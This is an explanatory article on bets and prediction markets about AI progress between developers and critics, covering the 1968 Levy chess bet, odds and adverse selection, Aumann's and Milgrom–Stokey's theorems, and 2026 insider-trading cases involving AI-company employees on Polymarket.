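# Betting and forecast markets on AI outcomes between developers and critics

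## What is a bet on AI, and who takes which side?

A bet on AI is an agreement between people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will do by some date. Each side puts up money, and the side that is right takes both stakes. Such bets go back at least to August 1968, when David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, bet two AI researchers that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

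The bet began at a party in Edinburgh, during a workshop run by Donald Michie, head of the university's department of machine intelligence. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in the young field of AI, in a friendly game of chess, and that McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he had easily beaten one of the programs of the day a few weeks earlier. He thought McCarthy was just being optimistic, so he proposed a bet of £500. Levy was earning £895 a year and did not expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called across the room to Michie, who asked for half of the bet, and the men shook hands on it.

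Seymour Papert of MIT joined the bet later. He was even more confident in the machines and offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy said this would be unfair to Papert and let him in for £250 on the ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote the chess program COKO, put in another £250 in the early 1970s. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one Michie had built or helped to build.

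For most of the decade, Levy played no formal match because he thought no program was good enough to be worth one, according to a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. By 1977, CHESS 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, had started to win tournaments against human players, and Michie invited Levy to play it at Carnegie-Mellon University that April. Levy won. Carnegie-Mellon's press release, *Chess match* (1977), reported that the university's own expert, the International Master Hans Berliner, had given the computer about one chance in ten.

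The deciding match, scheduled for six games, opened in Toronto on 26 August 1978 against the successor program, CHESS 4.7. Levy knew that the program looked only a few moves ahead, so he checked each position for short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose point lay beyond the range of its search. He overdid this in the first game and barely drew, then won the next two. Now ahead, he tried a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth game to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to the slow strategy and won the fifth game, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½ and made the sixth game unnecessary. The game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* confirm the score.

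Levy wrote in a February 1979 letter that three of the four losers had paid promptly. He added that Kozdrowicki had not paid and had not responded "in a positive fashion" to his calls and letters. The letter is reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*.

### The parts of a bet

A bet needs a claim, a date, odds, stakes and a judge. The handshake in Edinburgh covered only some of these, and according to Levy, nobody wrote the terms down.

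The claim in a bet can be ambiguous. McCarthy had talked of a program that could "beat" Levy, which could mean winning one game or winning a match. CHESS 4.7 won the fourth game, but Levy kept his money because everyone understood the bet to be about a match, as the 1977 press release describes it. The release also mentions a rule that favoured Levy, who could have a rematch if he lost or tied, while the computer could not have one in the same session.

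The bet's deadline was also unclear. Levy remembered it as the end of August 1978. According to the press release, he would win if no computer beat him before August 1978, which put the deadline a month earlier. The Toronto match started after the earlier deadline and, according to Levy's letter, ran into September, past the later one. Since Levy won, nobody had to decide which date counted. If he had lost the last two games, the parties could have disputed the result, and they had no judge to settle it.

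Levy did have a judge for a smaller bet in 1977. He wagered a case of Scotch against a case of vodka with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the team behind the Soviet program Kaissa. They bet on whether the team could program a computer to play the endgame of rook and pawn against rook correctly for both sides. They agreed that Yuri Averbakh, a well-known endgame expert and president of the Soviet chess federation, would decide. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost.

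Even a bet with clear terms settles only the claim in those terms, which may be narrower than the disagreement behind it. When McCarthy sent his cheque, he wrote that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but progress had come from programs that used what he called brute force, searching huge numbers of positions. The bet covered only the chess result, but he was interested in how a machine would reach it. Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz, but by 1984 he had stopped wanting new bets because he could see the programs improving. In 1989, eleven years after the deadline in McCarthy's bet, a program called Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0.

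### Odds and implied probability

The odds of a bet are the ratio between the two stakes, and they contain a probability. Suppose Ann stakes $1 against Ben's $4 that some event will happen. If it happens she gains $4, and if it does not she loses $1. When the event has probability *p*, her average gain is

4*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is zero when *p* is 0.2. Ann breaks even at 20%, and this is the implied probability of her bet: her stake divided by the sum of both stakes, or 1/5. For Ben, who is betting that the event will not happen, the same rule gives 4/5, or 80%. The two figures always add up to 100%.

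Whether the bet looks attractive to each person depends on how likely they think the event is. If Ann gives it a 50% chance, she expects to gain 5 × 0.5 − 1 = $1.50. If Ben gives it 10%, he expects to win $1 nine times in ten and lose $4 one time in ten, for an average gain of $0.90 − $0.40 = $0.50. Both expect to profit, even though one can only win what the other loses, because they assign the event different probabilities. Any implied probability between 10% and 50% would leave both expecting a gain. If they agreed on the probability, no odds would give both an expected gain.

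The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Ann whether or not the event happens, and that neither bettor learns anything from the other's willingness to bet.

Levy's accounts of the 1968 bet mention no odds, so the stakes were presumably equal and the implied probability was 50%. McCarthy said he was sure of his forecast and Levy was certain it was nonsense, so the terms suited both. The terms stayed the same as the evidence changed. Berliner's one-in-ten estimate applied to a single match, but it suggests even odds favored Levy by 1977.

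Probabilities can also come from many people instead of two. A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 20 cents has, for its buyer, the same implied probability as Ann's bet. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions with probabilities and are scored for accuracy, so nobody has to find an opponent.

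### Two kinds of critic

Most discussion of AI bets sets developers against critics. A developer here is a company that builds advanced AI or a person who works or recently worked for one. McCarthy and Michie were university researchers, but universities built much of the AI in 1968, and Michie hoped to build the winning program himself. "Critic" is harder to define because it covers people who would take opposite sides of the same bet.

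A capability sceptic expects AI to achieve less than developers say, or to take longer. In 1968 Levy was a sceptic about computer chess. Capability sceptics naturally bet that AI will not achieve something by a set date, such as winning a match or making the economy take off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, took this side in his bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI.

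A risk critic expects AI to be powerful and to do serious harm. Risk critics usually agree with developers, often the boldest ones, about how capable AI will become, but disagree about what a powerful system will then do. Suppose a developer and a risk critic both give some milestone a 60% chance of being reached by 2030, and a capability sceptic gives it 10%. At an implied probability of 20%, the developer and the risk critic both want to bet on the milestone, and only the sceptic will bet against it. If the question is instead whether AI will cause some defined disaster by 2030, the developer may say 2% and the risk critic 30%, which leaves plenty of room for a bet between them, at least in principle. The sceptic will probably side with the developer, but because they expect the systems to be too weak to cause the disaster.

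When a capability sceptic loses a bet on a benchmark, that does not count against the risk critic, who may well have been on the winning side. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that the American economy would grow very fast, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

### Barnett against Sanders

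A person's employer doesn't reveal which side they take, either. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who saw a decent chance that AI would cause explosive economic growth, made a bet on Twitter with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance of it. The economist Bryan Caplan reprints the main terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, either world economic output or world energy consumption in a single year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, merely recovering from a slump would not win the bet. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) also uses a rise of more than 30% in a year as its threshold for "explosive growth" in world output.

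Sanders pays Barnett $4,000 if either condition holds, and Barnett pays Sanders $1,000 if neither does. Barnett's implied probability is therefore 20%, the same as Ann's. Each stake is the later value of that sum invested on 1 July 2023 in a fund that tracks the American stock market. Both stakes grow or shrink together, so the odds stay at four to one. Caplan, who made a similar bet with Barnett for $2,000 against $500, says he also used the stock market because $2,000 in ordinary money will be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right. Tying the stakes to the market partly addresses the problem that a dollar may be worth different amounts in each outcome, though in a very rich world even the grown stake might matter less to the winner.

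Sanders, who bet against explosive growth, worked at an AI company. His undated Effective Altruism Forum profile describes him as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, and a forum post about an essay he co-wrote in 2023 already places its two authors at OpenAI and at another company's AI unit. The essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), considers AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that transforms the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. It argues that such AI is unlikely by 2043 because many uncertain things would all have to happen in time. If Sanders also put the chance of explosive growth at about 1%, he could expect to gain roughly $950 from the bet, in 2023 money.

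In the same essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect "stunning advancements" in AI over the next twenty years and think transformative AI is much more likely after 2043. Sanders doubts one claim about what AI will be able to do by one date, and he might change sides if the date were later or the claim less demanding. Levy's position was similarly mixed. In the last months of his bet against chess programs, he was also a paid consultant to Texas Instruments, helping the company write one.

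Barnett argues, as Caplan quotes him, that software is cheap to copy, so a workforce of AI systems could expand far faster than a human population and could improve itself as it grew. Caplan replies that growth on this scale would run into bottlenecks of resources, distribution, technology and above all politics, since a building permit can take a decade. The bet does not cleanly test these arguments against each other, because its terms leave out Barnett's exception for cases where people deliberately slow AI-driven growth. In such a case he would lose the money even if he were right about the technology. Caplan also has slightly better terms than Sanders, because his version has the same odds but drops the clause on energy, which leaves Barnett one way to win instead of two. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, stood at 85% for Caplan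 with 43 forecasters. At that probability Caplan's expected gain was about $125, so the forecast was fairly close to the odds the two men had agreed.

Few people seem to have bet publicly under their own names while working at an AI laboratory, as Sanders did. Brundage bet only after he had left OpenAI. A full count is impossible because nobody keeps a register of private bets, and traders on prediction markets can often use pseudonyms. No AI company is known to have staked its own money in a bet with a critic.

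## Why accept a bet from someone who may know more?

People sometimes offer a bet because they have private information, meaning evidence about the outcome that the other side lacks. Developers and critics can each have such information, and anyone who ignores this possibility can lose money on a bet that looked attractive.

An employee of an AI company may have used an unreleased model or seen its scores on internal tests, and may know how a training run is going and when the company plans to launch the result. Critics also have private information, though probably less often. An outside researcher may have found faults in a model and not yet published them, and a campaigner may have received a leak from inside a company. Most of this information concerns particular systems over the next few months. Ted Sanders, for example, could not have learned much about world economic output in 2042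 from OpenAI's internal tests.

### A bet offered after a good test result

Suppose a developer and a critic both start with a 30% prior (their probability before seeing new evidence) that AI will gain some capability this year. The developer then runs an internal test, which comes out favourable 80% of the time if the capability will appear and 20% of the time if it will not. If the result is favourable, he offers to bet the critic $1 at even odds that the capability will appear. Otherwise he offers nothing. The critic knows how reliable the test is and when the developer offers a bet, but she does not see the result.

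At first the bet looks favorable to her. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning $1 and a 30% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of 40 cents.

Over 1,000 such years, the capability appears in 300, and the test is favourable in 240 of those. It fails to appear in the other 700, and the test is favourable in 140 of those. The developer offers the bet only when the test is favourable, so he offers it in 380 years, and the capability appears in 63% of them. The critic wins 140 of these bets and loses 240, so she loses about 26 cents per dollar staked. Her expected gain of 40 cents depended on the 620 years with an unfavourable result, when she would have won 560 bets and lost 60, but the developer doesn't offer the bet in those years. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a bet to be offered mainly when the better-informed side expects to win it.

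The calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. A favourable result is four times as likely if the capability will appear as if it won't, so it multiplies the odds by four. The new odds are 12 to 7, or 63%. Neyman (2024) gives a medical example of the same rule in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for the sick as for the healthy, a positive test raises the chance of disease to about 1%.

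Changing the odds does not give both sides a reason to bet. Once the critic has understood what the offer implies, she and the developer both believe the probability is 63%. She expects to lose if the odds imply a lower probability, and he expects to lose if they imply a higher one, so they could agree only on 63%, where neither expects to gain. If the developer's results can vary in strength, even 63% is unsafe for her, because he would still offer the bet at that figure after an unusually strong result.

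### Aumann's agreement theorem

In the example, the critic learned the developer's evidence from his behaviour. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than knowledge. Both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann shows why this matters with an example that has four equally likely states, like the rolls of a four-sided die. Suppose Ann learns only whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Both want to know whether the roll is either 1 or 4, and the actual roll is 1.

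Ann knows the roll is 1 or 2, so she says 50%. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. Ann can tell that Ben is at one third because she knows the roll is not a 4, and Ben knows that Ann would be at 50% after any roll, so both know that they disagree. But Ben thinks the roll might be a 3. If it were, Ann would think a 4 was possible, and she would not know whether Ben was at one third or at 100%. So Ben does not know that Ann knows his figure, and their figures are not common knowledge.

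The disagreement disappears if they tell each other their probabilities, even if neither reveals what they saw. Ben announces one third, which makes it public that the roll is not a 4. If the roll were a 3, Ann would now know it and drop to zero. She announces that she is still at 50%, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 50% as well.

The proof starts from what is common knowledge between the two, which at the end of this conversation is that the roll is 1 or 2. Ann's private information may divide the remaining possibilities into several groups, but because her probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The probability that the shared prior gives on the public facts alone is an average across these groups, so it equals hers. The same is true for Ben, so their probabilities must be equal.

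Aumann also describes a harder case. Two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and each tosses it in private. If each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails, they will put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and one third. When they exchange these figures, both move to one half. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say two thirds. If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and they may need several more rounds of announcements to agree. A developer's "63%" could likewise rest on one test or on fifty.

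### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea behind Aumann's theorem from opinions to trades of any kind, including bets. They assume that nobody likes risk for its own sake, that no further deal could improve everyone's starting position, and that the traders agree on how evidence bears on the event, as the developer and critic agreed about the 80% and the 20%. Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that all of them find some new trade acceptable, none can expect to gain from it, and traders who strictly dislike risk will not trade at all.

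To see why, suppose there were such a trade, which at least one person expected to gain from and nobody expected to lose from. Before any information arrived, the traders could have agreed to make the trade whenever the facts that make it acceptable became public, and to do nothing otherwise. That plan would have looked good to them even then. But they started from a position that no deal could improve, so no such plan can exist, and therefore no such trade can either.

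Milgrom and Stokey use a bet to show how much reasoning this requires. In their example, Ann stakes $1 that an event will happen, Ben stakes $1 that it will not, and there are five possible clues.

| Clue | Chance of this clue | Chance of the event, given the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann cannot distinguish clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Ben cannot distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The actual clue is 3, so Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a two-thirds chance, while Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives it one third. If they consider only their own information, both accept the bet.

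A slightly more careful Ann asks whether she would learn anything from Ben's acceptance. Based on his own information, he would accept after either clue 3 or clue 4, so she learns nothing and still accepts. Ben reasons the same way.

A fully rational Ann also considers the other clues. Ben recognises clue 1 and would refuse the bet. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the clue must be 2, and she has only a 25% chance of winning. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". She should also refuse on clue 5, which she recognises. Ben can work this out, so he should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". Ann now knows that Ben will accept her bet only if the clue is 3, which makes the event exactly 50% likely. She has nothing to gain, so the slightest dislike of risk is enough to make her refuse.

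*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who discuss a proposed bet before making it. If they share priors, and each knows what kind of information the other could have, just discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

Few people reason through all these steps, and many bettors probably stop where the naive Ann did. The theorem is still useful as a check, because when a bet takes place, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) also includes the converse, showing that for risk-neutral people, no mutually acceptable bet exists if and only if their beliefs are consistent with a common prior. However, this result covers bets whose terms can depend on what each side privately knows. Ordinary wagers on AI can't have such terms, so a small difference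 in priors may not be enough to produce one.

### When the priors differ

Now suppose the critic starts at 10% and the developer at 50%, with the same test and the same rule for when the developer offers the bet. His favourable result moves his odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The critic infers the result from his offer, which moves her odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Both now expect to gain at any implied probability between 31% and 80%. At even odds, the critic expects to make about 38 cents per dollar staked. She would have expected 80 cents if she had ignored the offer, so taking it into account roughly halves her expected profit, but she is still willing to bet.

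This is consistent with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, which allows people to have different priors about the event but assumes they have already made every bet they want because of that difference. If the developer and critic had made those bets in January, a private test result in June would give them no reason to bet again.

The critic may have private information too, in which case the developer also has to consider why she accepts. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) models two people with different priors who each see a private signal between 0 and 1. High signals are more likely if the event will happen, low signals are more likely if it will not, and a signal of one half is neutral. The bet goes ahead only if both accept. Suppose the stakes are equal, the person betting on the event has a prior of 75%, and his opponent has a prior of 25%. If he ignored what her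 acceptance reveals, he would accept on any signal above one quarter. But she will accept only if her signal is unfavourable to the event, so he should accept only on a signal of at least one half. A signal of exactly one half would by itself leave his estimate at 75%, but her acceptance lowers it to 50%, which makes him indifferent to the bet.

In this example, the two people will bet only if the odds implied by their priors differ by more than a factor of four. A critic at 30% and a developer at 50% will not bet, because their prior odds are 3 to 7 and 1 to 1, a ratio of only 2.3. With priors of 10% and 50%, the ratio is nine, so they will bet if their signals are right. The factor of four depends on the signals Morris chose. More generally, he found that when signals vary smoothly enough, each person has a range of odds at which they will not bet either way, and that better information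 on either side tends to widen this range. A critic who declines to bet at her stated probability may therefore still believe it.

### Are different priors rational?

The possibility of a bet between careful people depends largely on whether they can reasonably have different priors. The game theorist John Harsanyi thought they could not. As Aumann summarises his position, differences in probability should come only from differences in information, so people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree anyway. He thought this counted against Harsanyi's view but was not conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in handling evidence.

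Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, attacked the idea of a prior itself. On one reading, the models describe only what people believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. There was then no earlier stage at which everyone was equally ignorant, and it is unclear what it would mean for people to have agreed at that stage.

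The economist Robin Hanson defends common priors by considering where priors come from. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain and randomly changed your prior, you would want to change it back, so some origins are evidently worse than others. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) concludes that rational people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same ones. Someone who keeps a different prior has to believe that "my prior had special origins", as Hanson put it in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*.

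Hanson's argument is somewhat persuasive here. A developer who became optimistic by working among optimists should ask whether he would believe the same in another job, and a critic should ask whether she would with different friends. But the argument does not identify the right common prior. For a new technology, one person may base a prior on the history of economic growth and another on the recent record of software, and there is no agreed method for choosing between them. It seems reasonable to treat different priors as normal in disputes about AI, but a large difference as a reason for both sides to be less sure.

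Different priors justify only some disagreements. If the critic at 10% and the developer at 50% both see the favourable test and agree on its reliability, they must update to 31% and 80% respectively. If the critic is still at 10%, she has ignored evidence she agreed was reliable.

### Do AI disputes come from priors or evidence?

Exchanging evidence is one way for the two sides to find out whether they disagree because they have seen different things or because their priors differ. If only their evidence differed, the exchange should bring them together. If their priors differ, both will change their odds, but the ratio between them will stay the same. In the example, the developer's odds are nine times the critic's both before and after the test.

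Bets on the distant future seem to reflect different priors more than inside knowledge. Barnett and Caplan, for example, have both made their arguments about explosive growth in public. Inside knowledge also evidently does not lead everyone to expect a quick timeline, as the case of Sanders shows. But an employee betting on whether the company's next model will pass a certain test by June may have already seen the score.

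Developers and critics can also see the same result and disagree about what it means. In the earlier example, both start with a prior of 30%. Now the critic thinks the internal test is too easy and would come out favourable 60% of the time even if the capability were not going to appear. A favourable result then raises her estimate only to 36%, while the developer's rises to 63%, so a bet at even odds suits both of them. This violates Milgrom and Stokey's assumption that traders agree on how to interpret signals. Such disagreements may be common, because capability sceptics often argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of general ability. They also suit betting, because an employee can disclose his test result and both sides will still have a reason to bet.

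### Other reasons to bet

People may also bet to reduce a risk they already carry, which is called hedging. Suppose an employee's shares will lose value if the capability does not appear. He might stake 75 cents against 25 cents that it will not. If the true chance of its appearing is 30%, he loses an average of 5 cents to his opponent, much as people on average lose money on insurance. Milgrom and Stokey exclude this motive by assuming that traders have already dealt with such risks. The opponent still has to be careful, because an employee who had seen an unfavourable test result, and so put the chance at only 10%, would offer the same bet and expect a profit.

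A critic may also be happy to pay for the attention that a public bet can draw to an argument. At the even odds of the first example, a $100 bet costs her $26 on average, which could be cheap if many people hear about it. But the more she values the attention, the less others can infer about her beliefs from her acceptance.

If the winnings go to charity, even the loser may value the donation. Suppose the critic values a dollar for her chosen charity as much as a dollar of her own, and a dollar for the developer's charity at 50 cents. Losing $1 then costs her only 50 cents. With a 63% chance of losing the even bet, she gains about 5 cents on average, whereas she would lose 26 cents in an ordinary bet. The developer also gains if he feels the same way about her charity. The no-trade argument does not apply, because the bet creates something they both value.

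Finally, one or both sides may be overconfident. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) examines which errors in processing information allow people to speculate against each other or keep disagreeing openly. A developer who overrates his internal tests and a critic who ignores why the developer is offering the bet can easily agree to it, each thinking the other is making a mistake.

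### Narrowing the information gap

The simplest remedy is for the developer to show the critic his test result before they bet. If they share a prior and agree on what the test means, both move to 63% and have no reason to bet, which at least saves the critic from a bad bet. If their priors differ, they can still bet, and she knows what she is accepting. But employees usually cannot share confidential results, and a developer who chooses what to disclose can leave out whatever would change her mind.

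The developer could tell the critic his probability and nothing else. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". That summary is harder to use when priors differ, because a developer at 80% may have seen strong evidence or may always have thought so. It helps to know what he believed earlier. If he published 50% before the test and says 80% now, his odds have risen by a factor of four, and the critic can apply the same factor to her own 10% to get 31%. Milgrom and Stokey found something similar in markets, where traders' information is easier to infer from the change in prices than from their level. The critic must still trust the second figure, which a developer who wants better odds has a reason to understate.

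The two can bet on a later date, far enough ahead that inside information helps little. Suppose they bet on whether the capability will appear in the next ten years instead of this year, again with a shared prior of 30%. The same internal test would be favourable 55% of the time if the capability will appear and 45% of the time if it will not, so a favourable result raises the probability only to 34%. Even knowing why the developer offered the bet, the critic can accept it at even odds and expect to gain about 31 cents per dollar staked. The drawback is the long wait for an answer, which Barnett and Sanders have also accepted.

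Both sides can give sealed forecasts to a third party before the developer runs the test, and agree to bet at odds between the two. If the forecasts are 10% and 50%, they might settle on an implied probability of 30%. Each side then expects to gain 20 cents per dollar of the combined stakes.

The commitment has to be binding. If the developer can withdraw after an unfavourable result, the bet goes ahead only after a favourable one, when the critic should put the probability of the capability at 31%. She is then betting against it at an implied probability of 30%, so her 20-cent advantage becomes a small expected loss. Early forecasts also don't protect her from information that the developer had before he wrote his down.

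A lower stake reduces the critic's expected loss but does not eliminate it. At $10, the critic in the first example loses $2.63 on average. A low limit may also change who offers to bet, because an employee has little reason to risk his job, and possibly prosecution, for $2.63. A larger share of the offers would then come from people who just want to back their opinions. The critic breaks even or better if at least 40% of the even bets she receives come from people who would have offered them whatever the test showed. Organisers of subsidised prediction markets instead cover some of the losses themselves, to give informed people a reason to trade.

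Small stakes also make a bet weaker evidence of confidence. Levy's 1968 stake was so large for him that nobody could have thought he was betting for show. A $10 bet between a well-paid engineer and a well-known critic protects both from adverse selection, but either could make it without much conviction.

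## What happens when employees of AI companies bet on what they know?

The developer in the earlier examples could offer a bet whenever his test result was favourable. A real employee who did this might lose his job. In 2026, American prosecutors began charging people with fraud over similar bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders use pseudonyms.

### The OpenAI dismissal

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for betting on inside knowledge. Gizmodo, summarising the story, quotes the company's finding that the unnamed employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI reminded staff that they may not use such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets".

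In an analysis included in the story, the financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events. A wallet is a cryptocurrency account whose owner can usually stay anonymous. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes some of the patterns. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, 13 new wallets placed more than $309,000 in trades. After Sam Altman lost his job as chief executive in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet heavily on his return, made more than $16,000 and then stopped trading.

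Patterns like these justify an investigation, but they do not prove that anyone had inside information. Some people will open a new account, place a large bet and win by luck, and others may have acted on a rumour. Suppose 4,000 people trade on a product launch and 40 of them are insiders. If a screening method flags 60% of the insiders and only 1% of everyone else, it flags 24 insiders and about 40 outsiders, so most of the flagged traders are innocent. An employer can investigate further than an outside analyst because it can compare the trades with its records of who opened which files.

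Few employers seem to have had explicit rules on betting in prediction markets. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that the outlet asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public relations firms and hedge funds about such rules in March, and found them at only a few. One was OpenAI, which had recently updated its policy. United Airlines had no rule that named prediction markets but pointed to its general ban on using one's position for personal gain. An employee may therefore still be barred from betting where no explicit rule exists.

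The platforms can also punish traders. Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, found that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

### The Spagnuolo case

Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, had a Polymarket account named "AlphaRaccoon". In late 2025 the account won more than $1 million on markets about Google's Year in Search, an annual list of the most popular searches. Edelstein (2026), in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*, recalls that people were already asking in December 2025 whether the account's owner worked at Google. Prosecutors unsealed their complaint on 27 May 2026.

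Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the rankings in an internal tool and then bet on them. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million in profit. The tool displayed a "Google Confidential" banner, and he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. Google told CBS News that all employees had access to the tool but that using the information to bet was a serious breach of its policies.

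If nearly all of Spagnuolo's bets won, as the government says, he paid an average of about 70 cents for each contract that paid $1, so much of the money must have gone on outcomes that other traders already thought likely. The best-known bet was instead on an outcome they thought very unlikely. Entrepreneur's *A Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million* reports an alleged $381 stake on the singer D4vd to be the most-searched person of the year, when D4vd's odds on Polymarket were near zero. Spagnuolo had allegedly opened the internal data three hours earlier. A bet placed soon after someone opens the relevant internal data is much stronger evidence of insider trading than a new wallet or a run of wins.

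Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, brought a civil case. These are still allegations. His lawyers told the judge in July that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. They have reportedly since argued that the purchases were bets, not swaps, the type of contract the commodities charge requires.

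According to press reports in November 2026, prosecutors also planned to add a count over bets on the release date of Gemini 3.0, a Google AI model. The charges announced in May concern only search rankings, so the new count would bring the case much closer to the bets that developers and critics make.

Spagnuolo may also be able to argue that American law does not apply to him. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026) point out in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that he lives abroad and allegedly used Polymarket's international platform, which bars American traders. The commodities law covers foreign conduct only if that conduct has a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. They think the government's best argument may be the harm to Google, an American company, but no court has yet tested that argument.

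### What makes such a bet illegal?

The legal theory is misappropriation, which holds that someone who secretly trades on information he has a duty to keep confidential deceives whoever entrusted him with it. The victim in Spagnuolo's case is therefore Google. The traders who lost money to him do not have to show that he lied to them.

The Supreme Court accepted this theory for securities trading in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). For event contracts, prosecutors rely on section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which forbid deception in connection with swaps. A swap is typically an exchange of payments that depends on something like an interest rate, but the Act's definition also covers contracts on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

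*United States v. Van Dyke* was the first case in which a court applied all this to a prediction market. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, allegedly helped plan the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say he placed 13 bets on Polymarket in the preceding week, staking about $33,034 and gaining $409,881, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). Those figures imply an average probability of about 7%. He has pleaded not guilty.

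Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) summarises her reasons. She held that the Commodity Exchange Act covers misappropriation, because Congress copied the relevant wording from securities law, where courts had long read it to cover misappropriation. She also held that confidential military plans can count as property, which the separate wire fraud charge requires.

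Garnett did not decide whether the contracts were swaps. Van Dyke argued that military and political events are not inherently economic. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), the government replied that investors in Venezuelan debt or companies dependent on Venezuelan oil could have used the same contracts to hedge. Garnett thought the answer depended on facts to be settled at trial, which was due to begin on 7 December 2026.

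Other courts have doubted that bets on sport are swaps. The platforms in those cases wanted their contracts to count as swaps because federal regulation might then protect them from state gambling laws. Capriel (2026) reports in *Polymarket Loses Bid To Block Mich. Gambling Enforcement* that a federal judge in Michigan saw "no logical way" to treat Polymarket's sports contracts as swaps. In November, the appeals court that covers New York, where Van Dyke and Spagnuolo face their charges, also seemed unconvinced that sports contracts differ from sports bets, according to Keely (2026) in *2nd Circ. Denies Kalshi, Coinbase Enforcement Shields*.

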